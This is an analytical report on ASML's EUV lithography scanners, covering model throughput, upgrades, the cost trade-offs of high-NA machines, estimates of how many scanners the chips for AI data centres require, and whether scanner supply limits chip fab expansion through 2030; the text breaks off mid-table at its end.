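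ASML expects machines with the new source to print about 330 wafers an hour, but the dates given for them vary. A Reuters report carried by CGTN (2026) gives 2030, based on an interview with Teun van Gogh, who runs ASML's low-NA business. Two months later, Fouquet said 2031. A roadmap published by Tom's Hardware lists a 330-wafer model, the NXE:4200H, for 2032–2033. All of these dates are too late to affect capacity in 2027 or 2028.

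The estimate above implies that a 1,000-watt source would cut exposure at 30 mJ/cm² to about 4 seconds per wafer. A machine printing 330 wafers an hour would then have just under 7 seconds to handle each one, slightly less than the 3800E probably needs now. Van Gerven reports that throughput should eventually reach 400 to 500 wafers an hour. That would require handling times of 3 to 5 seconds, so the stages would become a harder problem than the source.

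Stronger light also heats the pellicle, a thin membrane that keeps dust off the mask. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML's current pellicles let through over 90% of the light and work with 380-watt sources. Carbon nanotube pellicles, intended for sources of 600 to 1,000 watts, let through up to 97%. Because the mask is a mirror, the light passes through the pellicle twice, so the new material could deliver up to 16% more light to the wafer. Mitsui Chemicals is building capacity to make 5,000 of these pellicles a year.

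### Why 30% more machines means 45% more capacity

In July 2026 Dassen told investors not to look only at the number of machines. The 30% increase planned for 2027 would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 machines, because ASML would be selling faster models. The implied gain per machine is about 12%:

1.45 / 1.30 ≈ 1.12

*Q2 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) quotes Dassen as calling the 2026 machines "Bs and Es" and the 2027 machines "Es and Fs". "Bs" must be a transcription error for "Ds", since 2026 is the last year ASML expects to sell the 3600D in significant numbers. He also said most of the 2027 machines would be 3800Es, and every 3800E sold in the second half of 2026 would be the 230-wafer version. In October he expected only small quantities of the 3800F in 2027, according to *Q3 FY2026 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

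ASML has not published the exact mix of models. The following made-up one fits what Dassen said:

| Model | Wafers per hour | Machines in 2026 | Machines in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3600D | 160 | 17 | 0 |
| NXE:3800E, older version | 220 | 14 | 0 |
| NXE:3800E, current version | 230 | 34 | 76 |
| NXE:3800F | 260 | 0 | 9 |
| **All machines** | | **65** | **85** |
| **Combined wafers per hour** | | **13,620** | **19,820** |

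In this example, about three-quarters of the gain per machine comes from the disappearance of the 3600D. The faster 3800E and the first 3800Fs each contribute about half of the rest. If ASML delivered 17 rather than nine 3800Fs in 2027, the share from the 3600D's disappearance would fall to about two-thirds.

The gain from dropping the 3600D comes only once, so further gains in 2028 depend mainly on how quickly ASML introduces the 3800F. The 110 machines under study for that year would provide 44% more capacity than the 2027 machines if all of them were 3800Fs, and 36% more if only half were.

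Dassen's 45% compares one year's new machines with the previous year's. Total EUV capacity will grow more slowly because it also includes several hundred older scanners.

The effect is larger over a longer period. In 2019 ASML shipped 26 scanners, nine of them 3400Cs and the rest presumably 3400Bs. Together they could print about 2,900 wafers an hour at 30 mJ/cm², if a higher dose slows the 3400B as much as the 3400C. The 65 machines in the 2026 example can print 13,620 an hour, which is 4.7 times the capacity from 2.5 times as many machines.

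Faster models can also add capacity when unit sales are flat, as they were after 2021. On its July 2025 earnings call, ASML said it expected to provide about 30% more EUV capacity that year with about the same number of machines, according to Equibles' *Earnings Call Transcript* (2026).

Chipmakers pay for this extra speed. Dassen said in July that low-NA prices had historically risen closely in line with throughput, while customers got better imaging and alignment for free. A faster machine therefore saves them floor space and waiting time more than it saves them money on scanners.

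### Upgrades to scanners already in fabs

ASML offers upgrades for every version of its low-NA EUV and immersion scanners. ASML says many of them are mostly software and take little machine time, so customers get the extra output almost at once. A new scanner takes well over a year to build, including the work on its mirrors, and more time to install. It also needs clean-room space, which many fabs lack.

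Other upgrades change the hardware. Slides published by EUV Litho show a 3600D reaching 185 wafers an hour at 30 mJ/cm² in late 2022, 16% above its rating. They also show a new collector mirror that reflects more light. The first 3800Es were rated at 195 wafers an hour, and by July 2025 ASML had upgraded most of them to the full specification of 220, a gain of 13%. Going from 220 to 230 adds another 4.5%.

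An upgrade that stops the scanner costs some output first. The time a fab needs to make up the lost wafers is roughly:

payback time = downtime / gain in throughput

An upgrade that raises a scanner's output by 5% but stops the machine for a week takes about 20 weeks to make up for the lost wafers. If the machine stops for only a day, that falls to 20 days.

Small gains matter because so many machines are in use. ASML sold 302 EUV scanners from 2018 to 2025. If those machines now average 170 wafers an hour, upgrades that raised their output by an average of 5% would add as much capacity as about 11 new 3800Es. Software upgrades would not need more mirrors from Zeiss, unlike upgrades that require a new collector.

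Demand for upgrades rose quickly during 2026. In July ASML expected revenue from servicing and upgrades to grow by over 30% for the year. By October it expected growth of about 50%, to roughly €12.3 billion. Dassen attributed the better result in the third quarter mainly to upgrades. Servicing and upgrade revenue also covers repairs and DUV machines, so it does not show how much EUV capacity ASML added.

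Fouquet said in July that new scanners were going mainly to 2 nm production, while many upgrades were for earlier generations. Chipmakers largely use those earlier processes to make today's AI processors, so upgrades can relieve the shortage of these chips sooner than new fabs can. ASML plans more upgrade products for 2027 and 2028, but each machine's stages and optics limit how much faster it can run. Bringing a 3600D up to a 3800E's speed would probably take so many new parts that a new machine would make more sense.

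Immersion scanners are getting faster too. Dassen said in October that the main immersion models ASML ships in 2027 would print 330 wafers an hour, compared with 295 for the NXT:2100i, a current model.

### What high-NA machines gain and lose

A high-NA scanner can reduce the number of passes needed for the finest layers. In April 2026, Fouquet said that both memory and logic makers had reported replacing three EUV masks with one and cutting the number of process steps from 100 to 10, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). These are probably favourable examples, since chipmakers would try the machine first on layers where it helps most.

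The main drawback of high-NA scanners is a smaller exposure field. Their optics take in light over a wider range of angles, and the mirrors and mask would reflect it poorly if the optics shrank the pattern by a factor of four in both directions. The optics therefore shrink it by a factor of eight in one direction. With masks of the usual size, this halves the field from 26 by 33 mm to 26 by 16.5 mm, so the scanner needs about twice as many exposures to cover a wafer. The mask stage also has to move eight times as fast as the wafer.

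A field of that size holds a chip of at most 429 square millimetres, and large AI processors can be almost twice as big. ASML (2026) and Intel describe two ways to make these larger chips. Designers can arrange a chip so that its finest patterns fit within the smaller fields, or the fab can print it in two halves and stitch them together. Tom's Hardware reports that the EXE:5200B prints 175 wafers an hour at 50 mJ/cm², but only 135 with stitching.

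The machines also spend more time out of service. In July 2026 they were available 84% of the time (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end*). ASML was aiming for 90% in the fourth quarter and 93% later. Reaching 90% would cut each machine's downtime from 27 hours a week to 17 and let it print 7% more wafers.

By September, ten high-NA scanners were running at four customers, and ASML was shipping or installing three more. Customers had made more than 1.35 million wafer exposures with high-NA machines by mid-July. One scanner running nonstop at 135 wafers an hour could do that many in about 14 months, which means chipmakers have so far used the machines mostly for development.

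Intel is the exception. In July 2026, it was using high-NA scanners in volume production of some of its Panther Lake laptop processors, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). Intel prints certain layers of its 18A process this way and gets the same yield, or share of working chips, as with low-NA machines. It has qualified those layers for both kinds of scanner, so it can use low-NA if a high-NA machine fails. This is good evidence that high-NA works in a fab, but weaker evidence that it saves money, because Intel had already bought the machines for development.

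### Does high-NA pay?

TSMC considers high-NA scanners, at $400 million (about €350 million) each, too expensive for now, according to LaPedus's *ASML posts results; Intel Puts High NA EUV Into Production*. In May 2026, TSMC's Kevin Zhang presented the company's ability to get more from existing EUV machines as a strength of its research (Techzine, *ASML expects first High-NA EUV-based chips within a few months*, 2026).

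When an analyst raised TSMC's objection in July, Fouquet replied that ASML designs every new generation to lower the cost of printing a pattern. He said high-NA would be cheaper than multi-patterning once its machines were as mature as low-NA ones, and recalled similar discussions about low-NA in 2018 and 2019.

A simple calculation shows when each side is right. It gives the amount a chipmaker has to spend on scanners to print one finished layer an hour:

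cost = price × passes per layer / (throughput × availability)

The table assumes that a low-NA scanner costs €230 million, prints 230 wafers an hour and is available 93% of the time.

| Method | Scanner cost per layer an hour |
|---|---|
| Low-NA, two passes | €2.2 million |
| Low-NA, three passes | €3.2 million |
| High-NA, 84% available | €2.4 million |
| High-NA, 90% available | €2.2 million |
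| High-NA with stitching, 84% available | €3.1 million |
| High-NA with stitching, 90% available | €2.9 million |

One high-NA pass costs less than three low-NA passes, though only slightly less if the chip needs stitching. Compared with two low-NA passes, it costs about the same at 90% availability and clearly more with stitching. TSMC's position therefore makes sense as long as two passes are enough, particularly for large AI chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis also estimates that two low-NA passes may cost less than one high-NA pass.

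The table understates the benefits of high-NA because it leaves out the etching, coating and masks that a single exposure saves. It also compares high-NA at a dose of 50 mJ/cm² with low-NA at 30, and a low-NA machine would be slower at the higher dose. But chipmakers have to alter their buildings for high-NA machines, and Intel says assembling one takes 250 engineers six months.

TSMC now intends to use high-NA in volume production from 2030, according to ASML (2026), and expects the number of layers that need it to grow. ASML and TSMC are also promoting larger, 12-inch masks, which would remove the need for stitching. They want a pilot line for these masks by 2031 and scanners that can use them in production by 2033. Samsung and SK Hynix aim to use high-NA for DRAM in 2028, according to The Next Web's *TSMC backs ASML’s plan for bigger masks*.

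One EXE:5200B at 90% availability can do the work of 1.1 to 2.2 NXE:3800Es on layers that would otherwise need two or three low-NA passes. The range depends on the number of passes and on stitching. If ASML sold ten high-NA machines in 2028, they would replace about 11 to 22 low-NA scanners on those layers. On layers that a low-NA scanner can print in one pass, a high-NA machine would be slower and cost more.

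## From scanners to wafers to AI computing power

The number of scanners and their speed determine how many EUV passes the world's fabs can make in a year. The number of finished wafers also depends on how many passes each wafer needs:

finished wafers per year = scanners × wafers per hour × availability × 8,760 / EUV passes per wafer

A year has 8,760 hours. "Wafers per hour" here means the rate a scanner achieves in a fab while it is available, not ASML's rated throughput.

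A fab with 20 scanners that each print 75 wafers an hour and are available 90% of the time would make 11.8 million passes a year. If each wafer needs 20 passes, the fab can finish about 591,000 wafers a year, or 49,000 a month. If each wafer needs 25, output falls to 39,000 a month.

Real fabs produce slightly fewer wafers, because some passes don't lead to a finished wafer. Fabs run test wafers, discard damaged ones, and sometimes strip off a misaligned pattern and print it again.

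Outside estimates of the number of passes vary. Live in the Future's *ASML Just Announced 30% More EUV Capacity* (2026) gives more than 10 EUV layers for TSMC's 5 nm process, 20 to 22 for 2 nm, and, for 3 nm, about 25 in the first version and 19 in a later, cheaper one. One version of a process generation can therefore need almost a third more scanner time than another.

### One gigawatt of Rubin systems

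AI companies often measure computing power by the electricity their data centres can draw. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a podcast interview from March 2026, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, which he runs, estimated how many scanners it takes to make the chips for a one-gigawatt data centre. He based the estimate on Rubin, the generation of AI systems that Nvidia was about to release.

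He gave the number of wafers of each kind, 20 EUV passes per 3 nm wafer, and a total of about 2 million passes. The other pass counts in the table are inferred from that total, assuming 15 passes per 5 nm wafer.

| Type of wafer | Wafers per gigawatt | EUV passes per wafer | Total passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | About 15 | 0.1 million |
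| DRAM | 170,000 | About 5 | 0.8 million |
| **All** | **231,000** | | **About 2 million** |

Memory accounts for almost three-quarters of the wafers but only about 40% of the passes, because most of its layers don't need EUV.

Patel assumed a scanner prints 75 wafers an hour and is available 90% of the time. One scanner then makes 75 × 0.9 × 8,760 = 591,300 passes a year, so making 2 million passes in a year takes about 3.4 scanners. He rounded this to 3.5.

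Those scanners take a year to make the chips for one gigawatt, and the next year they can make the chips for another. In the same interview, he compared the $1.2 billion price of 3.5 scanners with the roughly $50 billion cost of a gigawatt of data centre. But if the scanners last ten years, they make chips for ten gigawatts, so their purchase price is only about $120 million per gigawatt.

The 3 nm wafer count may be too high. A Rubin processor contains two chips, each nearly the largest a scanner can print. Live in the Future estimates that a wafer holds about 65 chips of roughly that size, of which 39 work at a 60% yield. If each processor uses 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, one gigawatt could power 500,000 processors, and their chips would take about 26,000 wafers.

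The other 29,000 wafers would have to supply the central processors and network chips, most of which Nvidia is also moving to 3 nm. That seems like a lot for those chips. If 40,000 wafers were enough in total, a gigawatt would need 2.9 scanners instead of 3.4.

The number of EUV passes for each memory wafer could also rise. In July 2025, ASML (2025) told investors that DRAM makers were planning more EUV layers for their latest and future processes. With seven passes instead of about five, a gigawatt would need four scanners.

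### How many wafers scanners really print

Most scanners have printed far fewer wafers than their rating, so 75 wafers an hour is plausible for a machine that ASML rates at 230. *EUV Industrialization* (Maas, Lercel and colleagues, 2023), a set of ASML slides, gives the total number of scanners shipped and wafers exposed up to early 2023. Dividing the wafers exposed each year by the average number of scanners that year gives the average output per scanner. The figures start with the NXE:3400B.

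| Year | Wafers exposed | Average number of scanners | Wafers per scanner per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6 million | 39 | 18 |
| 2020 | 16 million | 66 | 28 |
| 2021 | 33 million | 104 | 36 |
| 2022 | 52 million | 151 | 39 |

These averages cover every hour of the year, including downtime. On the same basis, Patel's 75 wafers an hour becomes 67.5, still over 70% more than the 2022 average.

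The table understates the output of working scanners because it counts each one from the day it shipped. If a scanner takes six months to reach the fab, pass its tests and start production, the average for 2022 rises to about 47 wafers an hour. Some scanners were in research laboratories, which also lowers the average because those scanners weren't run to print as many wafers as possible.

Demand also affects the average. In the first quarter of 2023, when chip sales were weak, scanners exposed about 13 million wafers, or only 32 an hour each. Chipmakers had better scanners than a year earlier but less work for them, so low output in the past is not a reliable guide to what scanners can do during a shortage.

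The busiest machines did much better. In 2022, 51 scanners each exposed more than 500,000 wafers, an average of at least 57 an hour over the year. Only 15 had done so in 2021 and one in 2020. The best weekly result, for an NXE:3600D in June 2022, was over 2,900 wafers a day, or 121 an hour, which is 76% of the model's rating of 160.

The 3800E's rating assumes a fixed dose, a clean collector mirror and wafers with 96 full fields, according to Maas and colleagues. In a fab, the scanner may also have to wait for wafers from other machines.

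Contamination was a large part of the problem in the early years, Fred Chen wrote in *Revisiting how many EUV wafers per day*, a 2020 discussion on the semiconductor forum SemiWiki. He said that tin on the collector led to a few days of downtime every couple of weeks, and that masks needed cleaning after every 10,000 wafers.

The scanners in use in 2022 had an average rating of roughly 140 wafers an hour, so they achieved 28% of their rating, or about a third after allowing for installation. Today's scanners probably have an average rating of about 170. Patel's assumption works out to 67.5 wafers an hour, or 40% of that rating, which is reasonable and perhaps slightly optimistic for the machines already in fabs in 2026.

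There is some evidence that chipmakers are now using their scanners more heavily. *Message from our CFO, Roger Dassen* attributes the 26% rise in service and upgrade revenue in 2025 partly to heavier use of lithography machines at certain customers. It also cites the growing installed base and more upgrades to NXE scanners, so the revenue figure alone doesn't show how much more each machine printed.

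A rate of 75 wafers an hour is probably too low for 2030. By then, most scanners will be 3800Es or newer models, and their average rating could be about 220 wafers an hour. If fabs achieved half of that, each scanner would average 110 wafers an hour including downtime, or about 120 while available. Patel told his interviewer that he was ignoring throughput improvements for simplicity.

### The rule of 45,000 wafers a month

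An older rule of thumb gives almost the same result as Patel's assumption. *ASML to Ship 30 EUV Scanners in 2019* (Shilov, 2019) attributes to ASML the rule that each EUV layer requires one scanner for about every 45,000 wafer starts a month. By this rule, a fab that starts 45,000 wafers a month on a process with 20 EUV layers needs 20 scanners.

The 45,000-wafer figure may come from a target ASML set in 2016. In its first-quarter results that year, ASML reported achieving more than 1,350 wafers a day and aiming for 1,500, which is 45,000 over a 30-day month. This would explain why the figure is so low for machines that ASML already rated at 125 wafers an hour or more in 2019, though the match doesn't prove where the rule came from.

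A rate of 45,000 wafers a month is about 62 an hour. That average already includes downtime, so it should be compared with Patel's 67.5, which allows for 90% availability, rather than his 75. Patel's figure is less than 10% higher, so in effect he assumed that scanners in 2026 are only slightly more productive than ASML had hoped they would be ten years earlier.

As the table above shows, the average scanner had still not reached that target by 2022. Chen estimated 1,111 wafers a day per scanner for a quarter around the start of 2020, but he based this on a total of 5.5 million wafers that he had to read off a chart. That is more than a third of the 16 million that ASML's later slides show for all of 2020. Those slides imply an average of about 670 wafers a day per scanner.

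Individual machines passed the target earlier. ASML demonstrated more than 2,000 wafers a day, or 60,000 a month, with an NXE:3400C under a memory maker's production conditions. Live in the Future suggests 55,000 to 60,000 wafer starts as an updated rule for the 3800E. A 3800E running at half its rated throughput would process about 84,000 wafers a month.

A new fab with 50,000 wafer starts a month and 20 EUV passes per wafer would need 22 scanners under the old rule, but only 12 if each scanner can handle 84,000 passes a month. A chipmaker would probably buy a few more than 12 to have spare capacity for breakdowns.

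### What 700 scanners could support in 2030

Patel estimated that chipmakers already had 250 to 300 EUV scanners. He added 70 for 2026 and 80 for 2027, with yearly deliveries growing to 100 by 2030, for a total of about 700 by then. At 3.5 scanners per gigawatt, those 700 scanners could make the chips for 200 gigawatts of AI data centres a year if they made nothing else.

Patel used this to judge the goal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to add a gigawatt a week by 2030. That would be 52 gigawatts a year, or about a quarter of the total. Patel thought one company could plausibly get that much, but he didn't think everyone could get what they wanted. He expects ASML to become the main limit by 2028 or 2029.

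His starting number was slightly low. ASML's accounts and shipment slides together show about 305 low-NA scanners at the end of 2025, not counting models older than the NXE:3400B. A few may be no longer in use or in research laboratories.

ASML has also raised its plans since the interview, to 65 machines for 2026, 85 for 2027 and possibly 110 for 2028. Morningstar's *ASML Earnings* describes the 2028 expansion as very likely and reports that customers have begun making down payments with their orders.

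If ASML then delivered 110 a year in both 2029 and 2030, chipmakers would have about 785 low-NA scanners at the end of 2030. Other assumptions give totals from 717 to 855:

| Deliveries after 2026 | Low-NA scanners at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| 71 in 2027, then 92 a year | 717 |
| 85 in 2027, then 110 a year | 785 |
| 85 in 2027, 110 in 2028, then 20% growth a year | 855 |

Even the highest number is only 22% above Patel's 700. ASML's larger plans have a limited effect because most of the scanners that will be in use in 2030 already exist or were in the plans Patel knew about.

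Scanners that arrive during 2030 will also contribute little that year. If each takes six months to start production, the average number at work in 2030 will be about the number delivered by the end of 2029. That number is 675 in the middle case, so 700 is still a good estimate for calculating how many chips fabs could make in 2030.

The other assumptions matter more. In the following table, the number of scanners stays at 700 and availability stays at 90%, while throughput, the number of passes and AI's share of scanner time vary.

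| Case | Wafers per hour while available | Passes per gigawatt | AI's share | Scanners per gigawatt | Gigawatts per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's assumptions | 75 | 2.0 million | 100% | 3.4 | 207 |
| Average throughput of 2022 | 44 | 2.0 million | 100% | 5.8 | 121 |
| Higher throughput | 120 | 2.0 million | 100% | 2.1 | 331 |
| 25 passes per 3 nm wafer | 75 | 2.3 million | 100% | 3.8 | 182 |
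| AI gets half | 75 | 2.0 million | 50% | 3.4 | 103 |
| AI gets 30%, more passes | 75 | 2.3 million | 30% | 3.8 | 55 |
| AI gets half, more passes, higher throughput | 120 | 2.3 million | 50% | 2.4 | 146 |

The last row seems the most realistic for 2030, although AI's share is little more than a guess. Its total is lower than 200 gigawatts but still almost three times Altman's goal. Two of the errors in the original estimate partly cancel out, because 75 wafers an hour is too low for 2030 and a 100% share for AI is too high.

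Figures from the same interview give a rough estimate of AI's present share of EUV scanners. Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data centre capacity in 2026. At 3.4 scanners per gigawatt, making the chips for it would take about 68 scanners, or 22% of the 305 in use at the start of the year. The worldwide share is probably higher, since other countries are building data centres too. But many of the systems installed in 2026 use older chips that need fewer EUV passes, which would lower the share.

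If AI's true share is near 22%, the supply of AI chips can grow much faster than the number of scanners for several years. If that share rises to 50% by 2030 and the number of scanners rises to 700, yearly production would grow from 20 gigawatts to about 103, even at 75 wafers an hour. Production would then grow by about 50% a year, while the number of scanners would grow by 23%.

Patel said it was practically impossible to shift any more capacity from phones and PCs to AI, since Nvidia was already the largest customer of both TSMC and SK Hynix. That claim is hard to reconcile with a share of 22%. He may have been thinking mainly of TSMC's 3 nm lines, where he expects Nvidia to have over 70% of capacity by 2027. Many other scanners make conventional memory, or chips on processes that the newest AI systems don't use, and chipmakers would need time to convert those lines.

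Newer chips also do more calculations with the same electricity, so AI computing power can grow faster than the number of gigawatts. The number of scanners needed per gigawatt changes with each chip generation. If a future processor uses twice as much power for the same area of silicon, a gigawatt will need half as many logic wafers, even though the fab hasn't become more productive.

### How fast EUV capacity can grow

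Because fabs print with all the scanners they have, new deliveries only determine how fast EUV capacity grows:

growth in EUV capacity = (new scanners / installed base) × (speed of new scanners / average speed of the installed base) + gain from upgrades

If ASML delivered no scanners for a year, fabs could still make as many chips as the year before. If it delivered the same number every year, capacity would grow, but by a smaller percentage each time.

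The table below applies the formula to the plans for 2026 and 2027. It assumes that the 305 scanners in place at the start of 2026 are rated at 170 wafers an hour on average, and that upgrades raise the output of existing machines by 5% a year. The speeds of new machines are based on the hypothetical mix of models in the previous section, which matches ASML's statements.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
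| Low-NA scanners at the start of the year | 305 | 370 |
| New low-NA scanners | 65 | 85 |
| Growth in the number of scanners | 21% | 23% |
| Average rating of existing scanners, wafers per hour | 170 | 184 |
| Average rating of new scanners, wafers per hour | 210 | 233 |
| Growth in capacity from new scanners | 26% | 29% |
| Growth in capacity from upgrades | 5% | 5% |
| **Total growth in capacity** | **31%** | **34%** |

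ASML will deliver about 30% more scanners in 2027 than in 2026, but the total number of scanners will grow by only 23%. Similarly, Dassen's figure of 45% growth in the wafer capacity of new deliveries corresponds to only about 29% growth in total wafer capacity.

The 5% for upgrades is the least certain number in the table. Without upgrades, capacity would grow by about 26% in 2026 and 30% in 2027. A large upgrade programme could add more than 5% in one year, but fabs can't repeat the same upgrade the next year.

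These percentages refer to EUV passes. The number of wafers grows more slowly if each wafer needs more passes. If passes grow 34% and each wafer needs 5% more of them, fabs could make about 28% more wafers. Using existing scanners more heavily would raise that figure, and the low averages of 2019 to 2022 suggest there may be a lot of room to do so.

Keeping up this growth will require more deliveries each year. ASML could deliver 110 scanners in 2028, which would increase the total number of scanners by 24%. If deliveries then stayed at 110 a year, growth would fall to 19% in 2029 and 16% in 2030. To keep growth at 24%, ASML would have to deliver about 136 scanners in 2029 and 168 in 2030.

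Live in the Future estimated that ASML building 85 machines in 2027 instead of 65 would yield another 3 to 5 million large AI chips a year, assuming about half of the 20 extra machines go to advanced logic. But chipmakers' capacity will grow by more than that, because all 85 machines add to it. The same method applied to all 85 gives about 15 to 20 million additional chips a year.

ASML's July 2025 forecast of about 30% more EUV capacity was similarly ambiguous. It could mean that total capacity would grow by 30%, or that customers would add 30% more capacity than they had added in 2024. The second reading fits better because ASML was comparing its deliveries with those of 2024. Total capacity probably grew by about 25% in 2025, so the first reading would, by coincidence, also have been roughly right.

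New scanners take a long time to affect the supply of AI systems. If a scanner leaves Veldhoven in July 2027 and needs six months for transport, installation and testing, it begins production in January 2028. The first wafers may take another six months to finish, and the chips then need packaging and assembly into servers. The servers would reach data centres in the second half of 2028 at the earliest, and most chips from scanners delivered in 2028 would arrive in 2029 or later.

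## Whether scanners set the pace of fab expansion

Scanners are the binding constraint on leading-edge chip capacity if one more scanner would let chipmakers produce more wafers and more of any other input would not. A chipmaker with a finished clean room but no scanner to put in it is constrained by scanners. Faster deliveries from ASML won't help a chipmaker whose building is still under construction.

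### How to recognise a scanner shortage

If scanners were holding back new fabs, ASML would be building as many as it could, customers would be waiting longer, and prices would be rising. Finished clean rooms would stand partly empty, and chipmakers would run their existing scanners as hard as possible.

Empty clean rooms are the best evidence that scanners set the pace of fab expansion. Full order books and rising prices show that customers want more scanners than ASML can make, but other inputs can be scarce at the same time. A chipmaker may also order a scanner for 2028 before it knows whether the building will be ready. Chipmakers don't publish lists of idle floor space, so outsiders have to look at schedules. If a fab's building is complete but its production start keeps slipping, missing machines are a likely reason.

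| Sign | 2021–2022 | 2023–2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASML's output | As high as its suppliers allowed | Flat, probably below capacity | Rising every quarter |
| Orders | ASML could meet about 60% | Fell sharply, recovered late in 2025 | Nearly fill 2027 and extend into 2028 |
| Prices | Rose roughly with machine speed | Rose roughly with machine speed | Further increases due in 2027 and 2028 |
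| Finished clean rooms without scanners | Probably some | Unlikely | No public sign at TSMC |
| Use of existing scanners | Rising, but far below their rating | Low in early 2023 | Probably heavy, with strong demand for upgrades |

### The shortage of 2021–2022 and the slump after it

In 2021 and 2022 ASML could meet only about 60% of its customers' orders. Filling all of them would have taken about 1.67 times its actual output, which fits Wennink's remark in 2022 that capacity had to grow by well over 50%. Customers were also willing to take scanners that had skipped some factory tests, which suggests they had space ready for them. The shortage of scanners was therefore probably delaying at least some new production lines.

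The chip industry as a whole depended less on new EUV scanners than this suggests. Many of the scarce chips in those years, such as those for cars, were made with older processes that don't use EUV. And the average EUV scanner in 2022 printed only about a third of the wafers it was rated for.

Then demand fell. Patel recounts that memory makers lost money in 2023 and stopped building new fabs. ASML (2024) reported €2.6 billion of new orders in the third quarter of 2024, including €1.4 billion for EUV. That was enough to buy six or seven scanners, while ASML was delivering about 11 a quarter.

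The recovery was slow and hard to predict. In July 2025 Fouquet withdrew his forecast that sales would grow in 2026, and ASML's shares fell 11%, according to The Edge Singapore. Three months later EUV orders had reached €3.6 billion, their highest in seven quarters, but ASML (2025) said only that it did not expect 2026 sales to fall below those of 2025. It now expects 2026 sales to be more than a third higher than in 2025.

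Scanners did not limit chip capacity between 2023 and 2025, because chipmakers could have bought more but chose to wait. But the slump probably contributed to the present shortage. If Zeiss starts a set of mirrors about 16 months before the scanner ships, it began the optics for the first machines of 2027 around September 2025, when ASML was not sure that its sales would grow.

### The shortfall of October 2026

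In April 2026 Fouquet promised shareholders that ASML would avoid becoming the chip industry's bottleneck "by all possible means". He was already saying that chip demand was "outpacing supply", RTÉ reported. Six months later he announced that ASML's planned supply for 2027 and 2028 would not fully meet demand.

ASML has not said how large the gap is. According to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*, a Reuters article, the company is considering adding perhaps a dozen machines to the 110 planned for 2028. That would be an 11% increase, which is small compared with the increase ASML would have needed in 2022. But the dozen may reflect what ASML thinks it can build, and customers may want many more.

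In the same article, Han Dieperink of Aureus, a wealth manager that owns ASML shares, said that "ASML itself is now the bottleneck". He based this on ASML's own admission and on customers' interest in ordering for 2029 and 2030. Both are good evidence that scanners are scarce, but they don't show that finished clean rooms are waiting for them.

Orders can also exaggerate a shortage. Suppose two chipmakers need 20 scanners each but expect ASML to deliver only 80% of what they ask for. Each orders 25, so ASML receives orders for 50 machines when its customers need 40. To discourage this, ASML now asks for down payments that Dassen described as "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. Orders in late 2026 are therefore probably more reliable than those of 2022.

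ASML is not yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030. Dassen explained that the company did not want to fill those years with early orders and then have to turn away a customer that ordered later.

### What chipmakers were short of in 2026

TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, has said throughout much of 2026 that the company can't make enough chips. "We are trying not to become the bottleneck," he told reporters in June (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*). In July he said the gap between demand and capacity was far larger than outsiders imagined (TechNews, 2026, *魏哲家解析 AI 市況，先進製程產能缺口龐大，未來數年迎接極佳營運前景*). In October he said the gap was still large and that he couldn't tell whether it would widen or narrow (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

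Wei attributes the tight supply to construction time. Asked when supply would catch up, he said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and that he expected supply "to continue to be very tight", according to t.media. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* concluded from his April remarks that the shortage would probably last another three years.

TSMC has been less worried about equipment. The Reuters article reports that in July it did not expect equipment supply to constrain its expansion. By October its chief financial officer, Wendell Huang, was calling that supply tight, but he said TSMC had been planning capacity with its equipment suppliers well in advance. Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026) has a Chinese transcript of the call.

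TSMC's schedules support Huang's claim. Its second fab in Arizona is finished, workers are installing the machines, and production should begin in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned. A 3 nm fab in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, is on schedule for the first half of 2027, and TSMC has decided to build another there for the first half of 2028. If scanners were already holding up TSMC's new fabs, at least one of these dates should have been pushed back.

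However, TSMC is ASML's most important customer and orders early, so it may be the last to feel a shortage. A less influential customer could be waiting for machines while TSMC receives its own on time. TSMC also wants to convince Nvidia and others that it will deliver.

Equipment appears to be becoming a larger problem even for TSMC. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC fab equipment demand nearly doubles in six months* reported tool shortages during 2026. In December Wei joked that the chip shortage was the fault of ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research, according to TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026). Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that deposit and etch the films on a wafer, so the joke was not only about scanners.

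TSMC has nearly 20 fabs under construction, some of them for packaging. For a rough estimate of how many scanners it will need, suppose 12 of these fabs will use EUV, each with 30,000 wafer starts a month and 20 EUV passes per wafer. TSMC would then need about 85 scanners if each handled 84,000 passes a month, or 160 under the old rule of 45,000. ASML plans to deliver 260 low-NA machines from 2026 to 2028. That would be enough to equip these fabs, particularly since some will open after 2028, but if TSMC took 160, only about 100 would be left for other customers.

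Memory makers are more clearly short of buildings. They told ASML that they had sold all their output for 2026, according to Newsquawk's *ASML (ASML NA) CEO says AI investments translate into a "lot of demand"*. Patel says they built no new fabs for three to four years because prices were too low, then took three to six months to react when prices rose. He expects no significant new memory fabs until late 2027 or 2028. Micron has bought a fab in Taiwan from a maker of older chips, while SK Hynix and Samsung are fitting more production into their existing sites.

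Clean-room space seems to limit memory makers more than scanners do in 2026, and Patel expects that to remain true in 2027. But his claim that memory makers have "nowhere to put the tools" is somewhat exaggerated. In July ASML expected its system sales to memory makers to grow by over 75% in 2026, compared with over 25% for advanced logic, according to Statementdog. Those figures include DUV machines, but memory makers must be finding space for a lot of new equipment, probably by replacing older machines.

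### Which inputs take longest to expand

An input is more likely to become the limit if it takes longer to expand than everything else.

| Input | Approximate time to add more |
|---|---|
| Data centre | Less than a year; eight months for Amazon's fastest |
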